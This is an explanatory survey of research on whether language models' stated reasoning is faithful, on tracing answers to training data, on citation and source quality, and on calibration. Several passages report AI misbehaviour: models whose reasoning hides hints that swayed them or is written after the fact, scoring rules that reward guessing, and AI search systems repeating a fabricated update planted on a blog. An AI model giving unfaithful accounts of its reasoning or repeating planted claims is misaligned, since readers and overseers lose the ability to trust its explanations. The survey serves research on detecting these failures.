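Language models are unreliable at finding errors in written reasoning, or chain of thought, even though this reasoning can be read directly and so looks like a much easier source of evidence than a model's internals. Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C²-Faith*, took 450 mathematical solutions in which people had approved every step, and had a language model rewrite one step in each so that it no longer followed. Three language models then judged the whole solutions. They reported an error in 88 to 94 per cent of the altered solutions but identified the altered step in only 56 to 68 per cent. They also reported errors in 40 to 55 per cent of the intact solutions.

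Even a perfect judge of a model's stated reasoning would establish only that the steps are valid. The model could reach an answer by a shortcut and then write a valid argument for it, just as it could add citations after settling on an answer. Experimenters therefore test faithfulness by changing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. In the truncation test, they cut the reasoning short at various points and ask for the answer immediately. In the filler test, they replace all of the reasoning with dots. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the missing text. Experimenters can also insert a mistake or paraphrase the reasoning. If the model relies on its stated reasoning, the mistake should change the answer and the paraphrase should not.

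These tests check whether the answer depends on the reasoning. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, add the requirement that the question affect the answer only through the reasoning. If z is the question, x the reasoning and y the answer, they require:

p(y | z, x) = p(y | x)

Experimenters can test whether a model's answer depends on its stated reasoning by keeping the reasoning and swapping the question. If the answer changes to fit the new question, the model can answer without relying on that reasoning. *CASE* trains models to rely on the reasoning and then prevents the answer from drawing directly on the words of the question. This improves the scores, but the requirement is demanding. A person who checks a finished calculation against the question would violate it, even though their written working isn't misleading.

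### When does a planted mistake change the answer?

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran the mistake test on questions that Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, had answered correctly in at least three steps. They altered one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue from there. A language model then classified the 21,238 continuations.

| Questions | Correct before any change | Ignored the mistake | Corrected it in writing | Followed it to a wrong answer |
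|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The two middle columns are unreliable because, among continuations that reached the right answer, the share judged to have "ignored" the mistake ranged from 4 to 89 per cent depending on the judge's instructions. The last column is more stable, and human annotators agreed with it in 96 per cent of the cases they checked. The type of mistake doesn't explain most of the difference between the rows. Altered numbers led to wrong answers in 64.5 per cent of continuations on the arithmetic problems in BIG-Bench Hard, and mistakes in words did so in only 6.5 per cent on GSM8K.

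Jia and Mu infer that reasoning is decorative on easy tasks and "load-bearing" on hard ones, meaning that the answer depends on it. The claim about hard tasks seems better supported, though the interruption itself may have disrupted the model and caused some of the wrong answers. On an easy task, a model that reads "7" where it had written "2" still has the question in its input and can work the number out again. It may therefore have relied on its original reasoning even though it recovered when that reasoning was altered. Similarly, in the Berlin example, removing the first document looked harmless because the second was still there.

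Planting a hint can reveal an influence that the reasoning leaves out, which editing the reasoning can't detect. Experimenters add a hint to the question that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Chen, Benton and colleagues tested reasoning models this way in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Jia and Mu's summary, the models disclosed their reliance on hints less than 20 per cent of the time, though a single figure for several models and kinds of hint can only be approximate. A model could depend on every step it wrote and still fail this test, because it never mentioned what led it to those steps. The test can reveal only the influences that experimenters plant.

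### Correcting an intermediate result

It is often unclear how a planted mistake should affect the answer. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using tasks in which the intermediate result determines the answer. In one task, the model grades a chemistry student by marking each statement in a weighted list true or false, then adding up the score. If the experimenters change one entry from false to true, only one new score is correct.

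They corrected the model's intermediate result if it was wrong, and if it was right, they altered it so that it implied a different answer. The table shows averages over the 12 open models they tested, calculated from the results for each model.

| Task | Answer matches the model's own intermediate result | Answer matches the changed result | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | 63% | 58% | 46% |
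| Checking claims with sub-questions | 70% | 55% | 46% |
| Checking statements against tables | 29% | 48% | 22% |
| Predicting the output of computer code | 46% | 30% | 23% |

The second column is more informative than the drop from the first column to the last, which Somov and colleagues emphasise. That drop is roughly 17 to 24 points on three of the tasks, but it overstates the problem because passing two tests is harder than passing one, even for a model that treats both cases alike. Models followed a changed grading list almost as often as their own, but followed a changed record of a program's steps much less often than their own. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, matched its own record 74 per cent of the time and the changed record only 17 per cent. It could probably work out the program's output directly from the code, which was still in its input.

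Models also followed changes that introduced an error more often than changes that corrected one. This is worrying for anyone who wants a doctor or teacher to get a better answer by correcting a model's stated reasoning. Part of the difference may arise because corrections were possible only where the model had already gone wrong, and those questions were probably harder for it.

In a further experiment, eight models passed the intermediate result to an external program, which did the last step for them. The gap between the first and last columns then fell below three points in most cases. Telling models to give priority to the changed result helped little and sometimes did harm. The external program doesn't make a model any more likely to reason from what it wrote, since the model only has to copy the result across. But if the model copies the record accurately, the program guarantees that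 the final answer follows from a record people can inspect, though how the model arrived at that record is still unknown.

### Testing the same items from outside and inside

Two papers from September 2026 compare tests that edit text with tests that alter a model's internal activity. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026), the model gets a list of facts about invented names. It has to follow a chain of two to six of these facts and write down the name it reaches at each step. The invented names prevent it from answering from memory.

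For the text test, the experimenters replaced the name at one step with another and let the model continue. For the internal test, they left the text alone and replaced the activations at that name with those from a run in which the step had led to the other name. Both changes imply the same new final answer, and a test counted as a success only if the model gave exactly that answer, so a change to any other answer did not count.

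With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, editing the text produced the predicted answer in 88.2 per cent of cases, and patching the model's internals did so in 76.9 per cent. Patching at a random position did so in only 11.3 per cent. Among the items that received both tests, the model gave the predicted answer only after the text edit on 111 and only after the patch on 14. The gap between editing and patching was widest on the shortest chains, at 20 percentage points for two steps and 7 for six. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, editing produced the predicted answer in 67.6 per cent of cases and patching in 54.8 per cent. Its patching rate fell from 68 per cent on the shortest chains to 30 per cent on the longest.

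Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing text overstates how faithful the reasoning is, but their own method, patching, may equally understate it. They replaced the activations at one layer and left the original name in the text and in earlier layers, so the model could still use it when processing later words. An edit to the text changes everything the model can draw on from that point. Even when they patched the underlying fact in the prompt, the model gave the predicted answer in only 83 per cent of cases. The rate for stated steps was about 93 per cent of that ceiling (the paper gives 96). The true share of steps that the model used could well lie between the figures from patching and text editing.

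Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used a different internal test and found very little agreement. They ran each model twice, once answering directly and once after its reasoning. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many features of which only a few are active at once, to list the "concepts" active in each run. They then removed the concepts common to both runs and measured how far the probability of the answer fell.

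On a set of logic questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B, this measure correlated at only about 0.10 with the tests that edit the reasoning. It correlated at 0.25 with a test that makes the model unlearn the knowledge in a step, and at 0.30 with a score based on tracing internal circuits. The 0.30 is hard to interpret because a high circuit score indicates *less* faithful reasoning. Unless the sign has been reversed, a positive correlation would mean that the two measures disagree.

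Wang and colleagues find the weak correlations unsurprising because the tests measure different things. They add that no test can serve as the standard for the others, since nobody knows the model's true reasoning. That seems right, and it means that a "faithfulness score" can't be interpreted without knowing which test produced it. Their own test measures whether the model draws on the same concepts when it reasons as when it answers directly. Reasoning could fail this test because it did useful work that the direct answer skipped.

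### Unnatural inputs and average effects

One objection to all of these experiments is that they put the model in situations it would never create for itself. Jia and Mu concede this about their planted mistakes, one of which asserts in the middle of calm reasoning that "the answer is clearly (B) Golgi apparatus". A model may disregard such a sentence just because it doesn't fit the surrounding text. Patching has the same weakness, because it combines activations from two inputs into a state that neither input would produce.

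Jia and Mu reply that models increasingly do receive wrong steps they didn't write, for example from tools, retrieved documents or other models. The test is realistic for those uses but less so for explaining an ordinary answer, where milder changes would be more convincing. Experimenters could substitute a step that the model wrote on another attempt, or change a figure to one that a real document might contain. If those changes have the same effect as the artificial ones, the objection is much weaker.

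An average over many questions may not show how a model reached a particular answer. Van Dort and Heuss selected components by their average score on questions that shared one template. A head that accounts for 60 per cent of the effect on average might account for all of it on some questions and almost none on others. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, found this kind of variation when they repeated earlier work on how models choose between memory and a contradictory statement in the prompt. In a typical prompt, the model is told that the official language of Australia is Indonesian and is then asked for the language.

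Earlier researchers had identified attention heads that make the true answer more likely, and one group called them factual recall heads. Campregher and colleagues found that these heads suppress copying from the prompt in general, even when the statement in the prompt is true. Their effect also varied with the subject of the question, more so in the larger model. Someone who saw one of these heads act on a single answer, and knew only its original label, would have concluded that the model was recalling a fact, when the head was only suppressing copying from the prompt.

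Averages still help experimenters choose which components to examine. Experimenters can then patch the same component on the particular answer they want to explain, which gives a causal result for that case. The result depends on the second input they choose for comparison, so they would need to try several. A component may also seem unimportant because others do the same job, so they would need to patch related components together.

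### What would be enough?

Suppose a hospital's question-answering system recommends a dose, cites a guideline, and writes that it took the adult dose from the guideline and halved it for a patient with kidney disease. A convincing demonstration that it reached the answer this way would start with predictions. If the guideline gave 40 mg instead of 20, the stated adult dose should become 40 and the recommendation should change from 10 to 20. The experimenters would then need to carry out at least the following tests on this answer:

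- change the dose in the guideline, and separately change a number that should not matter;
- change the adult dose in the written reasoning while leaving the guideline alone;
- keep the reasoning and change the guideline or the question, to find out whether the model has another route to the answer;
- patch the activations at the stated adult dose, with patches at unrelated positions for comparison;
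- repeat the tests with other wordings and with doses that occur in real guidelines.

A model that does not follow an altered step should not automatically fail. If the step is changed to 40 mg but the dose in the guideline is still 20 mg, a careful pharmacist would go back to the guideline. The second test is therefore informative only together with the first and third, which show whether the model used the guideline or ignored both the guideline and the altered step. The model should also mention the discrepancy, because otherwise its written reasoning no longer describes how it reached the dose.

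None of the studies above tests the whole chain from source to reasoning to answer to citation. *How Do LLMs Cite?* covers the decision to cite but not where the answer comes from. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane trace the answer, but they use invented facts and no citations. The patching step also requires access to the model's activations. A hospital that rents a closed model could itself run the tests on the guideline and the question, and could edit the reasoning if the supplier exposes it, but it would have to rely on the supplier for the rest.

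## Can an answer given from memory be traced to training data?

A model given no documents in its input answers from parametric memory, which has no clear links back to individual texts. Removing documents from the input can't show where such an answer came from, because there are none to remove. In *Who Are All The Stochastic Parrots Imitating?* (2023), Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense point out that developers usually train models on text without information about its origin, so any source a model gives from memory is a reconstruction.

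Without help, models are bad at identifying the sources of answers they give from memory. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which chatbots invented up to 91 per cent of the references they gave from memory.

Suppose a model answers from memory that "Berlin is the capital of Germany". Its training data might include a quiz that asks "True or false: Berlin is the capital of Germany?", which contains the same words but doesn't support the claim. A French encyclopedia might support the claim without sharing the words. We don't know in either case whether the model would have answered differently if its developers had left that text out. Leaving out any single text would almost certainly not change the answer, because thousands of others state such a common fact.

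Shaier and colleagues want models to cite training texts that support an answer, even if those texts did not cause it. Such citations would help readers check the answer but would not explain why the model gave it.

### Finding the same words

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that finds exact matches between an answer and the training data. It works with OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training data. For one of these models the data come to 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). The tool takes a finished answer and then:

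1. finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training data, without running past the end of a sentence;
2. keeps the most distinctive ones, which are those that are long or contain rare words;
3. retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch;
4. merges overlapping stretches, and snippets from the same document;
5. ranks the documents with BM25, a standard formula for keyword search, by how well they match the question and answer.

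It can do this in about 4.5 seconds because its index sorts every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows. Looking up a phrase is then like finding a word in a dictionary.

Anyone with the training data can confirm a match by searching for the phrase, but whether the documents are useful is a matter of judgement. Across 98 conversations, GPT-4o rated 63.3 per cent of the top-ranked documents and 55.1 per cent of the top five as relevant. These figures may be slightly too high, because the developers had used the same judge to tune the tool. The ratings measure relevance to the topic, so a document could get the top score without supporting the answer. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it.

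Exact matching also misses sources that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it ranked the true source much lower than a competing method did. Each new name breaks the match, leaving short fragments that occur in many documents.

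### Estimating influence

Influence functions estimate how a model's output would change if one training text had counted for slightly more or less. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied them to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The formula is:

influence(z) = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here z is the training text, and L(z) is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts that text. f is the output of interest, such as the log-probability of "Berlin". ∇ is the gradient, the direction of change in the model's weights that raises a quantity fastest. H, the Hessian, describes how steeply the average loss over all the training data rises when the weights move.

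Giving a training text z more weight shifts the model towards predicting z better, while the rest of the training data limit the shift. The influence of z is the effect of this shift on f. Removing z from a training set of N texts should therefore change f by about −influence(z)/N.

The formula is easiest to check on a one-weight model that learns the average of its data. From 2, 4 and 9 it learns 5. If the loss is half the squared error, the influence of the 9 is 9 − 5 = 4, so removing it should lower the average by 4/3, to about 3.7. Retraining on 2 and 4 gives 3. The formula correctly predicts a drop but underestimates it, because removing one of three examples is a large change.

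With billions of texts that error would be tiny, but the formula also assumes that training ended at a unique lowest point of the loss. Large language models have many equally good sets of weights, and developers stop training before reaching any of them. Grosse and colleagues accept that influence functions predict the results of real retraining poorly in neural networks. They interpret their scores as the effect of a small adjustment that keeps the model close to its present weights and outputs. They could search only a fraction of the training data, so they probably missed some of the most influential texts.

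They found that a training text can fully support an answer but have little influence on it. A text had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. For a model completing "The capital of Germany is", the text "Berlin is the capital of Germany" could therefore have an influence close to zero.

### Influential texts often don't state the fact

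In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) measured whether a passage supports a fact separately from how much it influences the model's answer. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 365 million passages from the web. For each of 5,415 facts, they ranked the passages by several methods and kept the top ten from each. They used an entailment model to check whether each passage supported the fact. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on a single passage and recorded how much the probability of the answer rose.

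| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keyword search) | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko (search by similarity of meaning) | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar (their influence method) | 51.5% | 2.11% |

Keyword search was much better at finding passages that support an answer, while TrackStar was better at finding passages that make the answer more probable when the model takes an extra training step on them. This test may favour TrackStar because the extra step resembles what an influence method calculates. The resemblance doesn't guarantee a good score, though, since passages found by a cruder gradient method raised the probability by only 0.04 per cent. A more serious limitation is that training a finished model on a passage doesn't show what would have happened if the passage had been left out from the start.

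Some of the influential passages suggest that the model was guessing. For example, it correctly said that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the passage ranked most influential was about a political scientist in California called Alemayehu Mariam. The model may have associated the first name with Ethiopia and picked the capital. A citation to that passage would be useless for checking the answer, but we could learn much from it about how the model reached the answer. Chang and colleagues also found that influential passages supported the facts more often as models got larger and trained for longer.

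### Do the estimates survive a controlled test?

Retraining a model without a text can test that text's influence score, but *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) notes that doing this for every text is infeasible. Researchers have instead tested influence scores on facts that they taught models from known texts. *TRAK* (2023), which introduced an influence method of that name, used a benchmark of real facts that a model got right only after further training on texts stating them.

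Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, used invented facts so that earlier training could not have contributed. In one task, they taught a four-billion-parameter model that an invented function always returns a certain value, then checked how many of the documents teaching that fact each attribution method ranked highest. TRAK found the document about 90 per cent of the time when there was one per fact, but fewer than 10 per cent of the documents when there were 50, all worded differently. EK-FAC, the approximation that Grosse and colleagues had used, fell from 70 to 45 per cent. BM25 did well throughout, helped by the functions' distinctive names.

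With that much overlap, a low score for each document is not necessarily an error. But the documents should still rank above unrelated ones, and Yu and colleagues found one reason they often didn't. Only a few tokens in a document state the fact, and averaging over the whole document dilutes their effect on the score. The usual loss dilutes it further by multiplying each token's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If the model is 99 per cent sure of a token that states the fact, that token's gradient shrinks to a hundredth. Removing this factor and counting only the highest-scoring tokens raised recovery by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods, so at least part of the failure came from how the methods added up their scores.

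*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) trained a small GPT-2-style model on Wikipedia and tested it on 3,221 facts, each linking two names that occurred together at least ten times in the data. For the facts the model had learned, the study deleted every sentence containing both names (and, for rarer names, sentences containing either), then trained a second model on the remaining text. Accuracy fell only from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent.

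The small drop is the net result of larger changes in both directions. The second model failed on 261 of the roughly 660 facts that the first had learned, but it must also have got right about 160 that the first had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to the removal of competing answers, since a model that has seen less about Warsaw is less likely to name it as the capital of another country. Chance may also explain some of the losses and gains, because the team trained each model only once and the order of the data differed.

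They then applied influence functions to the 261 lost facts. At best, 26 per cent of the ten highest-ranked sentences for each fact contained both names. With the method that was most consistent overall, 66 per cent contained only one, such as "Paris" without "France". Many of these sentences may still have influenced the model by making one answer more likely in general. Testing this would require deleting the top-ranked sentences and retraining, but the researchers deleted sentences chosen by a rule. Such tests take a lot of computing time even for small models. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which used influence functions to study grammar, reports using about 5,700 GPU-hours to validate its results by retraining.

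### Training a model to name its documents

*Cite Pretrain* instead teaches the model references along with the facts. Huang and colleagues continued training Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model, on documents from Wikipedia, the wider web and scientific papers, plus a set of invented documents it could not have seen before. In "passive indexing", they put each document's unique title at the end of its text. In "active indexing", they added synthetic text about seven times the total length of the original documents. Some of it consisted of questions about a named document, and the rest consisted of questions that required several documents, with answers that cited their titles.

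The model was then trained to answer questions with citations. It could cite only titles on the list, so it couldn't make one up. The table gives the percentage of citations that were correct.

| Model | Wikipedia (ASQA) | Web pages (ELI5) | Scientific papers (SciQAG) | Invented documents (RepliQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, trained to cite but not on the documents | 20.0 | 5.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
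| Qwen, passive indexing | 24.1 | 8.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Qwen, active indexing | 30.9 | 29.3 | 32.6 | 24.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | not tested |

Active indexing greatly improves citation accuracy, but about seven in ten citations are still wrong. GPT-4.1's scores of zero are less informative than they seem, because it did not have the list of titles and a language model had written many of the web page titles. Wikipedia is easier because its titles are usually just the subject's name.

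The model could have been guessing titles that sounded right, so Huang and colleagues ranked all 6,822 RepliQA titles by how closely they resembled each question and its answer. The correct title ranked 208th on average. In a version of the model trained only on these documents, about 40 per cent of citations were correct even when the title bore little resemblance to the question and answer, compared with 56 per cent when the resemblance was obvious. The model had therefore learned real links between facts and documents.

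Those links don't show that the document produced the answer. The scoring counts a citation as correct if the document supports the claim or is the expected one, and a model trained to attach fitting titles could be post-rationalizing. The invented documents don't rule this out, even though their facts appear nowhere else. The model scored 24.2 per cent for correct answers on RepliQA without having trained on those documents and 31.9 per cent after active indexing, so many of its correct answers may not have depended on them. Training a copy of the model without a cited document or the synthetic text based on it would test whether the answer depended on that document. The original documents total only 390 million tokens, so the experiment should be feasible for a sample of answers.

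### Closed training data

Outsiders can't run most of these tests on a commercial model. OLMoTrace needs the full training data, which companies often keep private, and influence functions need the model's weights as well. Retraining requires the data and the details of how the developers trained the model. If a closed model names a book from memory, a reader can check whether the book supports the answer but not whether the model was trained on it. The company could run a trace and publish the result, but nobody else could confirm that it had searched all the training data.

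### Citing data and crediting its creators

The discussion so far has treated citations as a way to check or explain an answer. Silvello (2026), in *Data Citation for Large Language Models*, argues that scholarly citation also credits the people who did the work and records provenance, meaning where the content came from. He adds that scholars cite data as well as texts, and that research on citations by language models has almost entirely ignored data.

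Suppose a system queries a statistical office's database and answers that Berlin has more inhabitants than Hamburg. If it cites the whole database, the reader has to find two figures among millions. A useful reference would identify the query or the two rows. Silvello calls this the problem of granularity. The reference would also have to lead to the figures as the system read them, even if the office has since revised them, which is the problem of fixity. Database researchers had not fully solved either problem before language models appeared.

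Single facts are harder still, because knowledge graphs store facts such as (Aspirin, treats, Headache) without an author or title. A reader who sees "according to Wikidata" can't tell whether an expert entered the fact, a program extracted it from a paper, or software inferred it from other facts. Different people deserve credit in each case. If a fact derives from several sources, Silvello wants the credit split in proportion to what each contributed, and passed back along the chain to earlier sources.

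For training data, he would like a citation that lists the items behind an answer with a weight for each, but he says that current influence methods do not produce one. The experiments above also give reason for caution about basing payments on influence scores. The sentence about Alemayehu Mariam could earn more than an obituary of Alemayehu Shumye. If thousands of sites had copied a figure from one database, those sites might share the payment while the people who collected the figure got nothing. Sindlinger and colleagues likewise warn that misidentifying texts could lead to unfair compensation or unwarranted blame.

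Silvello's paper sets out a research programme and reports no experiments. He suggests starting with data that a system retrieves while answering, because the source is still available and the system can record exactly what it used. He thinks citing training data is realistic only for open models whose training data is documented.

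## When does a supported answer deserve belief?

If a reader has no other evidence, a supported answer deserves about as much belief as its source does. *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which a retrieved document dates Olivia Rodrigo's album *Guts* to 2022, though it came out in September 2023. An answer that gave 2022 and cited the document would be fully supported but wrong.

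A source can also mislead because it is out of date, like the page naming Bonn as the capital, which was right when it was written. A product review can be accurate in every sentence but leave out the main drawback. A growing number of pages are written by language models, and nobody may have checked them.

### An update that never happened

In Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop*, the search specialist Lily Ray describes asking Perplexity for the latest news in her field. It reported a "September 2025 'Perspective' Core Algorithm Update" from Google and cited two posts on marketing agencies' blogs. The posts, both apparently machine-generated, supported the answer by describing the update in detail, but according to Ray, no such update took place. Other sites repeated the story, and months later ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews were still explaining what the update had changed.

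Ray's theory is that automated sites copy one another until an invented detail appears on many pages. She hasn't traced the copying, but she did test whether AI systems would repeat a false claim from a single page. In January 2026 she published on her own blog a fake article about another update, adding that Google had approved it "between slices of leftover pizza". Within 24 hours AI Overviews repeated both the update and the pizza detail, although no other site made the claim. ChatGPT repeated the claim too, but added that it didn't match Google's formal announcements.

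When a BBC journalist ran a similar experiment, Google replied that "data voids", subjects on which the web has little information, can lead to worse results. That is a fair point, because a few planted articles can't show how often this happens. It is less reassuring for someone with an unusual question, who has few other pages to compare.

Copying matters because people reasonably treat agreement between sources as evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that a certain kind of site has a 0.8 probability of reporting it if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. One report multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2, or 4, which makes the claim 80 per cent probable. If a second site investigated for itself, its report multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. If the second site merely copied the first, it would have reported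 the claim whether or not it was true, so the odds stay at 4 to 1 however many copies follow. Both pages count as correct citations under citation precision, whether or not the second was copied.

### Scoring the sources

In *SourceBench*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored the pages that answers cite, not the answers themselves. They took 100 questions, 20 each from collections of shopping queries, multi-step factual questions, claims to check, debates and Quora posts. Eight language models with search, three AI search tools and Google's ordinary search returned 3,996 sources. A language model then marked each page from 1 to 5 on eight metrics. Three metrics cover the content's relevance, factual accuracy and neutrality. The other five cover how recently the page was updated, openness about its owner, openness about its author, the site's reputation and the layout's readability. Each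 content metric counts one and a half times as much as each of the others towards an overall score out of 100.

| System | Overall | Relevance | Factual accuracy | Neutrality | Site reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.1 | 3.92 | 4.77 | 4.55 | 4.74 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83.4 | 4.33 | 4.51 | 3.96 | 4.33 |
| Gensee (search tool) | 81.8 | 4.44 | 4.43 | 3.90 | 4.10 |
| Google, top five results | 79.9 | 3.95 | 4.22 | 3.78 | 4.23 |
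| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 78.5 | 3.69 | 4.08 | 3.62 | 4.18 |
| Tavily (search tool) | 78.3 | 3.55 | 4.07 | 3.80 | 4.16 |

GPT-5 came first on six of the eight metrics, but its pages were slightly less relevant than Google's top five. Gensee had the most relevant pages but came lower on reputation, so systems can score well overall with rather different sets of sources. All the systems except GPT-5 were within about five points of each other.

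The factual accuracy score is weaker evidence of accuracy than its name suggests. A page gets a 5 if it backs its claims with primary sources and a 3 if its claims are plausible but unsupported. The judge reads the page but doesn't check its claims, so a well-made fake about a recent event could get a respectable score. None of the eight metrics measures whether sources are independent of each other, so ten copies of one good page would count as ten good sources.

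The judge's marks may also be inaccurate. Two graduate students graded 45 pages, and the average difference between their marks and the judge's ranged from 0.37 points (for factual accuracy) to 0.91 (for freshness). Three of the eight differences exceed half a point, although the paper says they stay within it. The examples in the judge's instructions came from the same 45 pages, so its errors on new pages may be larger. One author is affiliated with the company behind Gensee, which came third.

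Jin and colleagues conclude that source quality strongly affects answer quality. On the multi-step questions, systems whose pages scored higher for factual accuracy tended to give more correct answers. But the comparison covers only nine systems, and the page scores are each system's averages over all 100 questions, not just the multi-step ones. Good sources didn't guarantee balance. On the debate questions, GPT-5 did best at covering different perspectives but came seventh of nine at acknowledging that the matter was disputed.

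A further experiment gave DeepSeek models different search tools. The paper reports that a model without reasoning but with the better tool found better sources than a reasoning model with the worse tool. However, their scores were 76.0 and 75.8, and the order reverses if the eight marks are combined with the formula from the main comparison. It is safer to conclude that better search and reasoning each helped by similar amounts.

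Rankings like these also depend on the questions. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues tested four assistants on 100 claims from topics prone to misinformation, and Perplexity had the most credible sources. In *SourceBench*, Perplexity's model ranked tenth of 12 and scored lowest for neutrality.

### Calibration

A reader who can't judge the source may still be able to find out how often the system is right. Many systems can attach a confidence to an answer, either as a percentage the model writes or as a probability calculated from its outputs. Calibration is the agreement between that confidence and how often the answers are correct. To measure it, testers usually sort answers into bins of similar confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

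ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total, accuracy_b is the share of the bin that is right, and confidence_b is the bin's average confidence. Take a system that gives 100 answers at two levels of confidence:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 0.15 |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0 |

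The error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. The system is overconfident, but its confidence is still useful. If it answers only the first group, its coverage (the share of questions it answers) is 60 per cent and it is right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent if it answers everything. However, it then misses 24 questions that it would have answered correctly.

A low ECE does not guarantee that confidence will help in this way. If the system gave each of the same 100 answers a confidence of 69 per cent, its ECE would be zero, but nobody could use the confidence to pick out the better answers. ECE also averages within each bin. The 60 answers at 90 per cent might be 30 to common questions, all correct, and 30 to rare questions, only half of them correct. Someone with a rare question would then see a confidence of 90 per cent on an answer that had a 50 per cent chance of being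 right.

Shen and colleagues apply expected calibration error (ECE) to references that a model writes from memory, such as "Amsterdam is the capital of the Netherlands", with a confidence of 0.8. A reference counts as correct only if every fact in it is correct. Readers have no source page to check, so a calibrated confidence gives them at least some idea of the risk of error, though they may not act on it sensibly.

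### Disagreement between repeated answers

Another way to estimate uncertainty is to ask the model the same question several times. Comparing the wording of the answers would be misleading, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore measured disagreement in meaning:

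1. The model answers the question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. An entailment model or a language model puts two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other.
3. The semantic entropy is −Σ p_c log p_c, where p_c is the probability of cluster c. In a simpler version, p_c is just the share of the answers that fall in it.

If ten answers all have the same meaning, the entropy is zero. In one of the paper's examples, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. If six of the ten answers were KRAS G12C and four were KRAS G12D, the entropy would be about 0.67.

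The method's results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models date from 2023. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, it scored 0.790, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. This means that in roughly 79 per cent of pairs of one wrong and one right answer, the wrong answer had the higher entropy. Entropy based on wording scored 0.691. The clustering sometimes went wrong. For example, when a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in some answers and "1 October 1998" in others, the method treated this as disagreement and flagged a correct answer.

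Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect confabulations, which are errors that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. It can't detect an error that the model makes every time. If the training data repeat a common misconception, all ten answers may contain it, and their entropy will then be zero, just as it is for "Berlin". *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) also warns that wrong answers need not come from random guessing. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) examines repeated errors and suggests misconceptions in the training data and biases from later training as possible causes, but doesn't settle which is responsible.

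Retrieval can have the same effect. If all ten attempts start from the two blog posts about the "Perspective" update, they will probably all describe that update. Ten answers from one model using one set of documents are no more independent than ten pages copied from one another.

### Why guessing pays

A system that is unsure can abstain (decline to answer). Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests discourage this. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A model with probability p of being right would average p points by guessing and none by abstaining, so it should always guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way, and the tenth gives only partial credit for admitting uncertainty. Letting the model search doesn't remove the incentive, since guessing still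 earns more points on average when the search finds nothing.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deduct t/(1−t) points for each wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 (the paper prints 2) and 9 for 0.9. For the 100 answers above, the total scores would be:

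| Threshold | Penalty | Answer all 100 | Answer only the first 60 | Answer none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 69 | 45 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 38 | 30 | 0 |
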